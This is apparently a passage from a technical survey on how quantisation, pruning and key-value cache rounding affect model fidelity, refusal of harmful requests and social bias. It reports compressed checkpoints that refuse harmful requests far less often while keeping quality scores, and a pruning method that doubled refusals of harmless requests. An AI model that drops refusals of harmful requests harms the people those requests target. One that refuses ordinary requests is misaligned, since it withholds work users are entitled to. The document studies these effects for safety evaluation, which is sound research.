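Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose two texts have an average KL of 0.01 nats per token. If every token has a KL of 0.01, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If a tenth of the tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none, that average is only about 0.03. Flips scale with the square root of KL at each token, so the uneven text has about a third as many. Solutions to school mathematics problems are uneven in this way, because the model is almost certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence. Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the shift at every token.

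Published KL figures are a less reliable guide to which configuration has more flips when they come from different models and texts. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of configurations whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both used the same model and text, the one with the lower KL had more flips in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs. When total variation was used instead of KL, the figure was 1.3%.

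Whether a KL value counts as large also depends on which models are being compared. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) notes that 0.1 bits per byte of text is a substantial change between checkpoints saved 1,000 training steps apart, but a minor difference between models of different types.

#### Why the ratio is close to one

Total variation does not have to match the flip rate. A token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the difference between the two highest probabilities. In the undecided case above, the difference is 0.10, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.05. This rule puts an upper limit on the overall flip rate, but compression produces far fewer flips than the limit allows. Across the configurations, the flip rate was a median of 16% of the limit.

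The match has to do with how the gaps are spread. If only two tokens compete, a small move $\Delta$ in a gap $g$ shifts $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,\Delta$ of the probability, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If gaps of every size are equally common, with density $\rho$ per nat, the average total variation is

$$\rho\,\Delta \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\Delta$$

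which is also the expected flip rate.

Real text departs from this in two ways that largely cancel out. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips relative to total variation. Less likely tokens also gain and lose probability, which adds to total variation without causing many more flips. Random noise in the logits reproduces the measured ratio to within about 4% on average, so the ratio should hold for changes that behave like noise but might not for fine-tuning.

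#### Predictions on code and on new models

Almeida Felicio also registered predictions before generating new data, and tested them on Python code written by eight of the 19 models. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. The registered range was wide, from 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the ratios is more impressive than the fact that they fell within it. The square-root law also held in all eight.

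The other three predictions concerned the conversion from KL to flips, and each failed in at least half of the models. The prediction that every kind of change would stay within 5.5% of a shared KL curve failed in all eight models, with deviations of up to 43%. That test was very strict, since only 38% of the original combinations of model and text would have passed it. But the typical deviation was also three times as large on code as on the earlier texts. Pruning half the weights spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than other methods did, so it caused more flips than its KL would suggest. In a later, unregistered check, the median deviation was 7.5% against KL but 2.7% against total variation.

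A further registered test used three new models and included both simulated checkpoints and checkpoints running on real low-precision software. For the real checkpoints, the ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 in 37 of 38 cases. But the median ratio on code fell below the registered minimum of 0.99 for Mistral-Nemo (0.91) and Granite (0.987). When flips on one text were used to predict flips on another, the median error was 10% to 16% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL. Total variation therefore predicts the number of flips on a new text well, but not exactly.

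KL can also exaggerate how much a method reduces flips. Gemma 3 models trained for 4-bit rounding had 29% to 57% of the KL of ordinary models rounded to the same format, but 55% to 77% of the flips, as expected if flips scale with the square root of KL. The usual relations also held in two mixture-of-experts models. Changes in which experts the model used accounted for 7% to 15% of the flips at 4 bits.

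Speculative decoding tests these predictions in practice. A small draft model proposes tokens, and a larger model keeps those it would have generated itself. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%, while KL was off by 18% to 22% on code.

#### Limits of measurement

Very small differences are hard to measure. When the models ran at 16 bits, the two leading tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, so even a tiny numerical error could change which one was chosen. Two programs running the same uncompressed model chose different tokens at about 0.2% of positions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by changing the software, restarting it or changing the batch.

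The KL calculation can also be wrong. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard KL function in the machine-learning library PyTorch is least reliable for the checkpoints closest to the original. In a comparison of two ways of running the same model, the function's error exceeded 600% at two common precisions.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

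The rate of token flips does not measure whether a model's answers have become worse. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL of 0.10 nats on school mathematics and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda pruning raised it by 4.8.

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a metric for compressed language models, but they counted changed test answers instead of changed tokens. Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by about 43%.

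The table gives some of their MMLU results. Each cell shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the percentage of answers that flipped.

| Chat model | GPTQ, 8 bits | LLM.int8() | GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | +0.07 / 0.43 | −0.10 / 3.35 | −0.14 / 6.49 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.01 / 0.26 | −0.55 / 3.32 | −0.45 / 4.26 |
| Yi-6B | +0.15 / 1.40 | 0.00 / 3.62 | −1.53 / 9.36 |

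The 4-bit version of Llama-2-13B is only 0.14 points less accurate than the original, although about one answer in 15 has flipped. LLM.int8() and 8-bit GPTQ both leave accuracy almost unchanged, but LLM.int8() flips several times as many answers.

Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change of answer on a four-option question has more ways to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between a model's two best options. For Llama-2-70B, the average margin was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers changed more easily. In one 4-bit version, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. The original model got 63.2% of the questions right, so the changes to right answers lost the 4-bit version about 3.2 points. The changes to wrong answers affected another 4.9% of all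 questions, and about half of those answers became right, which reduced the net loss to 0.8 points.

Gains can cancel losses in this way only if the original model gets some answers wrong. If it refuses 99 out of 100 harmful requests, compression can add at most one refusal, which can cancel only one lost refusal.

#### Longer answers

Flips were more common on problems that require several steps of reasoning. Dutta and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+ on GSM8K before and after 8-bit rounding. Accuracy was 69.5% both times, but 12.4% of the answers had flipped. On TriviaQA, a set of easier factual questions, the Llama-2-70B models had flip rates of 2% to 5%.

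Dutta and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions and uses GPT-4 to score the replies out of ten. Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 with LLM.int8() and to 6.80 with 4-bit GPTQ, although both versions had lost only about half a point on MMLU. But an 8-bit version of Llama-2-13B scored 6.86, higher than the original's 6.52, even though 8.65% of its MMLU answers had flipped. They attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring. The same noise makes the smaller declines uncertain, so MT-Bench is weaker evidence than the counts of changed answers. They describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not be followed by visibly worse performance.

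They also argue that errors can cancel out in perplexity. When they added random noise to a model's log-probabilities, perplexity stayed at 5.70 while the share of text tokens the model would have chosen fell from 61.3% to as low as 21.5%. But the noisy probabilities no longer add up to one, and rescaling them would raise the perplexity, so shifts that large in a real checkpoint would show up in its perplexity.

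#### When token and answer flips come apart

Total variation closely matches flips for tokens in running text, but this match does not carry over to the answers on a particular test. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) ran five base models on four benchmarks, both in their original 16-bit form and in five GGUF formats. They measured total variation at the first token after each prompt and compared it with the share of answers that flipped.

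| Model and test | Format | TV | Answers flipped | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CausalBench | Q4_0 | 0.030 | 78.5% | 53.7%, 48.9% |
| Gemma-2B, CausalBench | Q4_0 | 0.166 | 98.7% | 50.1%, 48.9% |
| Gemma-2B, BoolQ | Q2_K | 0.270 | 0% | 62.2%, 62.2% |
| Teuken-7B, PIQA | Q4_0 | 0.560 | 4.8% | 68.9%, 68.7% |

On CausalBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, the original Gemma-2B answered no every time. After 4-bit rounding, it apparently answered yes almost every time. About half of the correct answers are yes, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points even though nearly every answer changed.

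The two measures differ partly because Qamar and colleagues scored whole candidate answers but took total variation from a single token. If the correct options have little probability at that token, most of the total variation may come from other words. Also, if a model slightly prefers "no" on every question in a test, the same small shift towards "yes" can flip all its answers. In running text, however, Almeida Felicio found about as many shifts in one direction as the other.

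### Distance does not give direction

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, divided answer flips into gains, where only the compressed checkpoint is right, and losses, where only the original is. If $V$ answers flip out of $N$, and a fraction $f$ of the flips are gains, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

If ten answers flip on a 100-question test, the score stays the same with five gains and five losses, but drops by four points with three gains and seven losses. The same calculation applies to a refusal rate if a gain means a new refusal. KL might help predict the number of flips, but the change in score also depends on how many are gains.

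Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 28 GGUF files of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, using benchmarks that included coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. Across all files, those with a higher KL tended to have lower average scores. The rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the files closest to the original, it was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, and neither was statistically significant.

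In this group, KL still correlated with the number of flips, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but its correlations with the share of gains were only −0.14 and −0.41. There were exceptions, such as visual mathematics problems with Qwen's reasoning mode turned on, where a higher KL went with a larger share of losses.

The evidence for the collapse is weaker than the two near-zero correlations suggest. The researchers limited the group to files below a KL at which the correlation stopped being significant, so the weak correlation partly follows from how they chose the group. They got similar correlations after selecting files that kept at least 99% of the original's score, but this removes most of the variation in scores that KL could have predicted. Each group also has only 16 to 22 files, so the confidence intervals are wide, from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen. Near-original files may be too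 similar for these benchmarks to rank. The best-scoring Qwen file had six times the KL of the file closest to the original, but their average scores were close, at 0.731 and 0.724.

A test on single prompts avoids some of these problems. Nikolić and colleagues took programming tasks that only one of two compressed Qwen files solved and checked whether the file that solved each task also had the lower KL on it. It did in only 42% to 49% of cases, slightly worse than guessing. A program can differ from the original model's version and still work, so KL is an especially poor guide to correctness on programming tasks.

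### When fidelity guarantees a behaviour

High fidelity can limit how far a behaviour changes, even though it does not reveal the direction. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. Let $P_x$ and $Q_x$ be the original model's and the checkpoint's distributions over whole responses to prompt $x$. For any set of responses $B$, the rates $b(M)$ and $b(M')$ of the two models satisfy

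$$|b(M)-b(M')| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{TV}(P_x,Q_x) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(P_x\,\|\,Q_x)}$$

where the averages are over the prompts that define the behaviour. The second inequality is a form of Pinsker's inequality. Qamar and colleagues prove a closely related result, that grouping outputs into broader categories cannot increase total variation.

The KL between whole responses is the sum of the KL at each token, averaged over responses the original model generates. It therefore grows with response length, and the limit loosens quickly. The table shows the limit for 200-token responses.

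| KL per token | KL per response | Largest possible change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.0009 | 0.18 | 30 points |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 points, so no limit |
| 0.108 | 21.6 | no limit |

A different inequality, which gives a tighter bound at high KL, would still allow a change of 93 percentage points for the 2-nat response. The values 0.0009 and 0.108 are Almeida Felicio's medians for plain rounding to 8 and 4 bits. Although they come from other texts, they suggest that the KL from even 8-bit rounding is usually too high for a useful guarantee on long responses.

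Much of the divergence in a long response probably affects only the wording, so the behaviour should usually change by less than the limit. But the change can come close to the limit when one token decides the behaviour. In the earlier example where the refusal rate fell from 73% to 38%, the KL was 0.26 nats, which allows a change of up to 36 points. The actual change was 35. If the opening tokens settle whether a response is a refusal, only their divergence counts. At 0.01 nats per token, five opening tokens limit the change to 16 points, while the full 200 tokens would set no limit.

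These limits apply when the models sample from their full distributions. Under greedy decoding, a tiny shift can reverse a near tie on every prompt, so the refusal rate could change completely even when the total variation is low. It can change by at most the share of prompts whose response changes at all. If 1% of tokens flipped independently, 87% of 200-token responses would change somewhere. Almeida Felicio found that flips tend to cluster, which lowers this figure, but the limit would still be a weak guarantee.

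#### Rare prompts in a corpus average

A rare behaviour can change greatly even when average total variation is low, just as it can when average loss rises only slightly. Suppose the total variation between whole responses averages 0.01 over a corpus in which, as before, one prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request. If the responses to those requests changed completely, their total variation would be 1, which would add only 0.001 to the average. The refusal rate could therefore fall from 100% to zero and account for just a tenth of the measured average. To guarantee that the refusal rate changed by no more than 10 percentage points, the corpus average would have to be no higher than 0.0001.

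The comparison therefore has to use the prompts that matter. When both models are available, Almeida Felicio recommends counting flips directly. For refusal, this means comparing the two models' decisions on each request. The total variation between whole responses is still useful if it can be estimated, because it puts an upper limit on how much any behaviour can change on those prompts, including behaviours nobody thought to test.

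## Refusal of harmful requests

Researchers have counted refusals in dozens of compressed chat models. Some 4-bit checkpoints refuse harmful requests about as often as the original models, some refuse far less often, and a few refuse more often.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports some of the largest losses among studies of rounded weights. It examines whether a developer can skip safety tests on a compressed checkpoint whose answers have kept their quality.

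### Ten checkpoints that kept their quality but refused less

Kadadekar tested six models with 1 to 7 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. All six were tested in GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2, and five of them were also tested in both 4-bit AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ. This gave 51 combinations of model and format, including one baseline per model. Kadadekar measured quality with a coherence score and with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare an answer with a reference answer by meaning and by shared wording, respectively. The safety tests covered refusal, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to prompts written to get around refusals.

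A checkpoint counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline but its refusal rate has fallen by at least 10 points. If quality has dropped by 2 to 5 points, it is a near case. Nine checkpoints were hidden dangers and one was a near case.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
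| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (3 bits) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (2 bits) | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K (2 bits) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

All these refusal figures are multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per checkpoint. If so, the smallest loss is 25 refusals. Even if 60 decisions had changed in total, counting both directions, a net loss of 25 would be more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

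How refusals are counted matters more. The figures in the table appear to come from a search for refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the answers. By Gemma's count, no 3-bit checkpoint changed by more than 8.18 points, so the 3-bit Llama would not reach the 10-point threshold. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change the category of any of the ten checkpoints, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma's figures for the 3-bit Llama.

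### GGUF against AWQ and GPTQ

The losses were concentrated in two formats. The last column gives the largest change in either direction, as judged by Gemma.

| Format | Checkpoints | Hidden or near cases | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.36 |
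| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

GGUF formats of 5 bits or more hardly changed refusal. Q4_K_M did equally well on this measure, but one of its six checkpoints failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. AWQ and GPTQ also use about 4 bits, yet their largest changes were around 20 times as big. Four AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints were not labelled "hidden danger". Two of these were versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B whose quality also collapsed, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

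Differences in software, as well as rounding, may have contributed to this contrast. The study has one baseline per model, and the baselines seem to belong to the GGUF series, which Kadadekar ran in llama.cpp. The AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints used other software. If the two set-ups placed different chat markers around the user's message, a model could refuse less often for a reason unrelated to its weights. Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore gains of more than 8 points would fit this explanation, since rounding rarely improves answers that much. Running the 16-bit models in the same software and with the same prompts as the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints would show whether the set-up affected refusals.

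The study's computing budget includes quantising all 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints, so Kadadekar also seems to have made them. Copies published by other people could behave differently.

### Quality scores and their changing sign

Kadadekar then correlated quality with safety across each model's formats. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore, for example, correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three. Pooling the models into one average correlation can hide this disagreement, so a developer could trust a quality score that rises as safety falls in their model.

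The split could have arisen by chance. If a coin toss decided each sign, six models would disagree on 31 out of 32 combinations on average, and all 36 combinations would show a split about a third of the time, assuming they were independent. The result is therefore compatible with quality having no relation to safety, and also with a relation that reverses between models. In either case, quality would be a poor substitute for a safety test. Kadadekar treats the signs as a rough screen and bases the main conclusion on the ten checkpoints.

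### Probes inside the models

Kadadekar also looked for an internal warning sign in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints. One probe compared the refusal direction before and after compression. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that this single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, stayed above 0.97 in every checkpoint, including those whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 60 points.

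A cosine measures only where the refusal direction points, not how far a harmful request moves the activations along it or whether later layers turn that movement into a refusal. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the distance in 14 altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Versions whose activations moved further towards refusal tended to comply less often (rank correlation −0.54). But the version whose behaviour changed most complied less often even though its activations moved away from refusal, so the distance is not a dependable warning sign either.

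Another of Kadadekar's probes picked out "safety-associated" neurons, defined as the 5% in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantisation caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others. The extra error appeared in the checkpoints in general and did not distinguish those that kept their refusals from those that lost them. Neurons with large weights tend to have both large differences in activity and large rounding errors, which may explain part of the extra error.

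The other two probes measured changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token and in its confidence. Neither separated the failing checkpoints from the rest. The study had only 11 compressed checkpoints, seven of which failed, so it could have missed a moderate association.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

The wording of refusals was more informative. Models often begin most of their refusals with the same few words, and in the failing checkpoints these openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar combined four features into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index:

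- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the share of openings that are unique
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly the refusals are spread among them
- the average length of a refusal

The score combines the change in each feature from the baseline, scaled from 0 to 1, and gives more weight to features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, it flagged all ten problem checkpoints for safety testing and rated 23 of the 45 compressed checkpoints as low risk.

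The weights, scaling and cutoff came from the same 45 checkpoints. To check for overfitting, Kadadekar left out one checkpoint at a time and recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44. The result was the same. But the check kept the same features and cutoff, and other versions of the left-out model remained in the data. Kadadekar therefore recommends recalibrating the score before using it on other models or software.

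The much cruder rule of testing every AWQ, GPTQ, 3-bit and 2-bit checkpoint would also have caught all ten problem cases, and would have selected 23 checkpoints for testing instead of 22. Computing the score also requires the checkpoint's responses to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

All six models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar worked alone, used language models as judges without a human check, and tested only single English prompts. The ten cases still show that a quality score can miss a large change in measured refusals, but they are weaker evidence about how often AWQ or GPTQ causes such a change.

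### Studies that found smaller changes

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. The models generated about 322,000 responses, which six language models judged. For seven of the nine models, 4-bit AWQ left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lowered it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

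Earlier work also found cases where compression did no harm. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness, according to *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognise danger. Trustworthiness is broader than refusal, so this only partly supports the same conclusion.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, did find losses, whose size depended on the method. They used 1,067 English prompts, chosen because GPT-4o predicted that a model would decline them on ethical grounds. Besides AWQ, they tested QUIK, which keeps the most important parts of the weights unrounded, and QuIP# and AQLM, which replace groups of weights with entries from a shared list. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

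| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.50 | 83.13 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.25 | 76.38 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.44 | 79.48 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.25 | 70.10 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.03 | 77.88 |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits also gave more safe answers than QuIP# at 4 bits. A developer therefore cannot choose a safe method from the number of bits or from results on another model.

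Five linguists also rated some of the Llama answers. With QuIP# at 2 bits, the share of safe answers fell by 11.8 percentage points. About half of that drop came from a rise in unsafe answers, from 7.4% to 13.5%, and most of the rest came from gibberish and repetition, which Kharinaev and colleagues counted separately.

### What could explain the disagreement

Comparing results for a single method, 4-bit AWQ, narrows down the possible causes.

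| Study | Model | Measure | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | Refusals | −61.8 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | Refusals | −22.7 |
| Kadadekar | Mistral-7B | Refusals | −15.9 |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | Successful attacks | +17.5 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Compliance | +1.0 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Safe answers | −1.7 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers | −3.6 |
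| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers, English | −2.7 |

Model size cannot fully explain the differences in lost refusals. In Kadadekar's study, the 1-billion-weight Llama lost far more refusals than the 3-billion-weight one, but Kaya found almost no change in a Llama that also had 3 billion weights. Kadadekar also reports a much larger loss for Mistral-7B than Kharinaev and colleagues do, although the versions of the model may differ. The two studies of Llama-3.1-8B agree closely.

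How firmly the original model refuses seems to matter more than its size. Before compression, SmolLM3-3B had the weakest defences of Prasad and Pal's nine models. Compression raised its attack success rate by about 0.9 in log-odds. The same increase would take a model with stronger defences only from 2% to about 5%, as explained earlier for behaviours held by a wide margin.

The effect on refusals also varies among 4-bit formats. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled by 4.33 points, while AWQ lowered it by 3.67. However, AWQ also lowered the model's instruction-following score by 5.66 points, compared with 1.00 for plain rounding. AWQ's apparent gain in safety may therefore come partly from making the model less capable.

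The measured loss also depends on the choice of prompts. Rounding Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with AWQ lowered its score by only 0.6 points on XSafety, the larger collection from which Kharinaev and colleagues drew their prompts, but by 3.6 points on their selection. A multiple-choice safety test was even less useful, because a version of Llama that others had altered to stop it refusing scored 73.9%, the same as the original.

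Decoding affects individual answers more than average rates. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four models on 876 harmful prompts with different temperatures and random seeds. Between 18% and 28% got a refusal in some runs and an answer in others. Prasad and Pal also found that higher temperatures made decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of attacks changed little. They found no general tendency for temperature and quantisation to worsen each other's effects. A difference in decoding could therefore explain why two studies disagree about a particular prompt, but probably not a 20-point gap in their average rates.

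Size, nominal format and decoding therefore don't explain Kadadekar's large AWQ and GPTQ losses well. The small changes in the GGUF checkpoints are easier to accept, since Kaya also found no significant change with Q4_K_M. A difference in prompt formatting between the baselines and the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints is a plausible cause of the large losses, though nobody has tested it. How refusals were counted may contribute too, but Gemma's labels also showed changes of more than 50 points.

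### How the rounding error sets the direction

Kaya offers a reason why careful studies might still disagree about the direction of smaller changes. The study registered its main tests in advance and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed versions. On 400 prompts that disguise harmful requests, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and a 4-bit version 34.8%. The 4-bit version stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. An 8-bit version showed no significant change.

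The 4-bit Llama refused harmful requests more often, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones. Its refusal rate for plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often at 4 bits, but only in a separate stress test. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya altered the original Llama by the same amount as rounding had, but in different patterns. The table shows the change in compliance.

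| Change to the original weights | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|
| The real rounding error | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 |
| The real error with its sign reversed | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | −1.1 |

The shift was roughly proportional to the error, as expected from the first-order argument, but the model's loss grew much faster. On the model's own harmless replies, half the error raised the loss by only 0.005 nats per token, while the full error raised it by 0.038. A perplexity test would probably miss the half-size error, even though that error reduced compliance by more than half as much as the full error did.

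It is unclear how much of the shift depends on the exact error. The reversed error's effect was not significant by itself. Of the six random errors, the three that shuffled the real errors among nearby weights lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, while the three made of fresh noise raised it by 2.5. Part of the shift may therefore come from features that shuffling preserves, such as the sizes of the individual errors.

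If Kaya is right, each checkpoint has its own error, so two studies can round the same model to the same number of bits and find changes in opposite directions. Among Kaya's other 4-bit versions of Llama, GPTQ lowered compliance by 5.2 points and MXFP4 by 16.0, while AWQ and Q4_K_M had no significant effect. These differences are large enough to explain much of the disagreement over small shifts, but not Kadadekar's losses of more than 50 points.

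The newest model in Kaya's study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, dates from July 2025. Results from such small models are weak evidence about the much larger open models released in 2026. Some of those, such as Kimi K3, have no public 16-bit version to compare with.

### Rounding the key-value cache

Compression can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without changing its weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), rounded only the key-value cache, the model's stored results for earlier tokens. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, and a Qwen model with its cache rounded to 4 bits lost 90.3%. The number of bits at which refusal collapsed varied widely between model families.

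Xu and colleagues trace the differences to extreme values in the cache. If one number in a group is 20 and the others are near 1, a shared 4-bit scale has a step of about 2.9, so the numbers near 1 round to zero. If the signal for refusal is alongside such extreme values, rounding can erase it. In models where the signal is elsewhere, giving each channel its own scale almost completely solves the problem. A safety test therefore needs to use the deployed model's cache settings as well as its weights.

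### Refusal after pruning

Pruning can increase refusals if it targets the weights behind unsafe answers. Si, Li and colleagues (*Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, 2026) adapted Wanda's score to find weights that contribute more to a model's unsafe answers than to its safe ones. They then removed about 3% of the weights in small steps, checking the effect on both kinds of answer as they went.

| Mistral-7B | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality score, out of 10 |
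|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Pruned in steps | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Pruned all at once | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |

The stepwise method nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but the model then refused about twice as many harmless requests. In two larger Mistral models, the share of unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3% and from 15.8% to 3.8%, while needless refusals rose by about 8 percentage points in each. The method also worked on an 8-bit version of Mistral-7B. Before pruning, that version gave unsafe answers 20.7% of the time, well within the uncertainty of the original's 22.8%, so 8-bit rounding made little difference to its safety.

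These results do not carry over to pruning for efficiency, which usually removes half the weights rather than 3% and selects them without regard to refusal. Such pruning could raise or lower the refusal rate, so each pruned checkpoint needs to be tested separately on both harmful and harmless requests.

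## Social bias in compressed models

A language model shows social bias when it describes or treats people differently because of a group they belong to, such as their age, sex or religion. Researchers studied how compression affects such bias before chat models became common. As Rath and Maliakkal recount in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruning an image classifier consistently harms its predictions on some pictures more than on others. A year later, they reported that compression worsens the unequal treatment of under-represented groups. Average accuracy can hide these uneven effects, much as average loss can hide a change on rare prompts.

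In chat models, bias is harder to count than wrong labels on pictures, and the results depend heavily on the test.

### Three kinds of test

All the studies below use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test built on real stereotypes. As an invented example, suppose people from the north of a country are stereotyped as always late. A question could describe a northerner and a southerner who had a meeting at nine, and ask which of them came late. Nothing in the description shows who did, so the right answer is "can't tell".

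If a model picks the stereotyped person $s$ times and the other person $a$ times in $N$ questions, some researchers report the stereotyped share, $s/N$, and others report the net score, $(s-a)/N$. The table shows three imaginary models on 100 questions.

| Model | Can't tell | Northerner | Southerner | Stereotyped share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 7 | 3 | 7% | 4% |
| More careful | 96 | 3 | 1 | 3% | 2% |
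| Guessing | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33% | 0% |

The guessing model looks the most biased by its stereotyped share and the least biased by its net score.

StereoSet compares the probabilities a model assigns to three continuations of a text: one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one unrelated. Ideally, the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped continuation than to the anti-stereotyped one half of the time, but a model whose probabilities are random also scores 50%.

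An open-ended test might ask for a short story about a northerner's first day in a new job. The model has to invent many details, and there is no "can't tell" option. If each of 20 details has an independent 2% chance of matching the stereotype, 33% of the stories will contain at least one stereotyped detail. If compression raises that chance to 3%, 46% will. A model can therefore pick "can't tell" almost every time in the multiple-choice test and still write many stereotyped stories. Open-ended tests also need a judge, usually another language model, to decide what counts as a stereotype.

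### Answers that flip while the scores stay level

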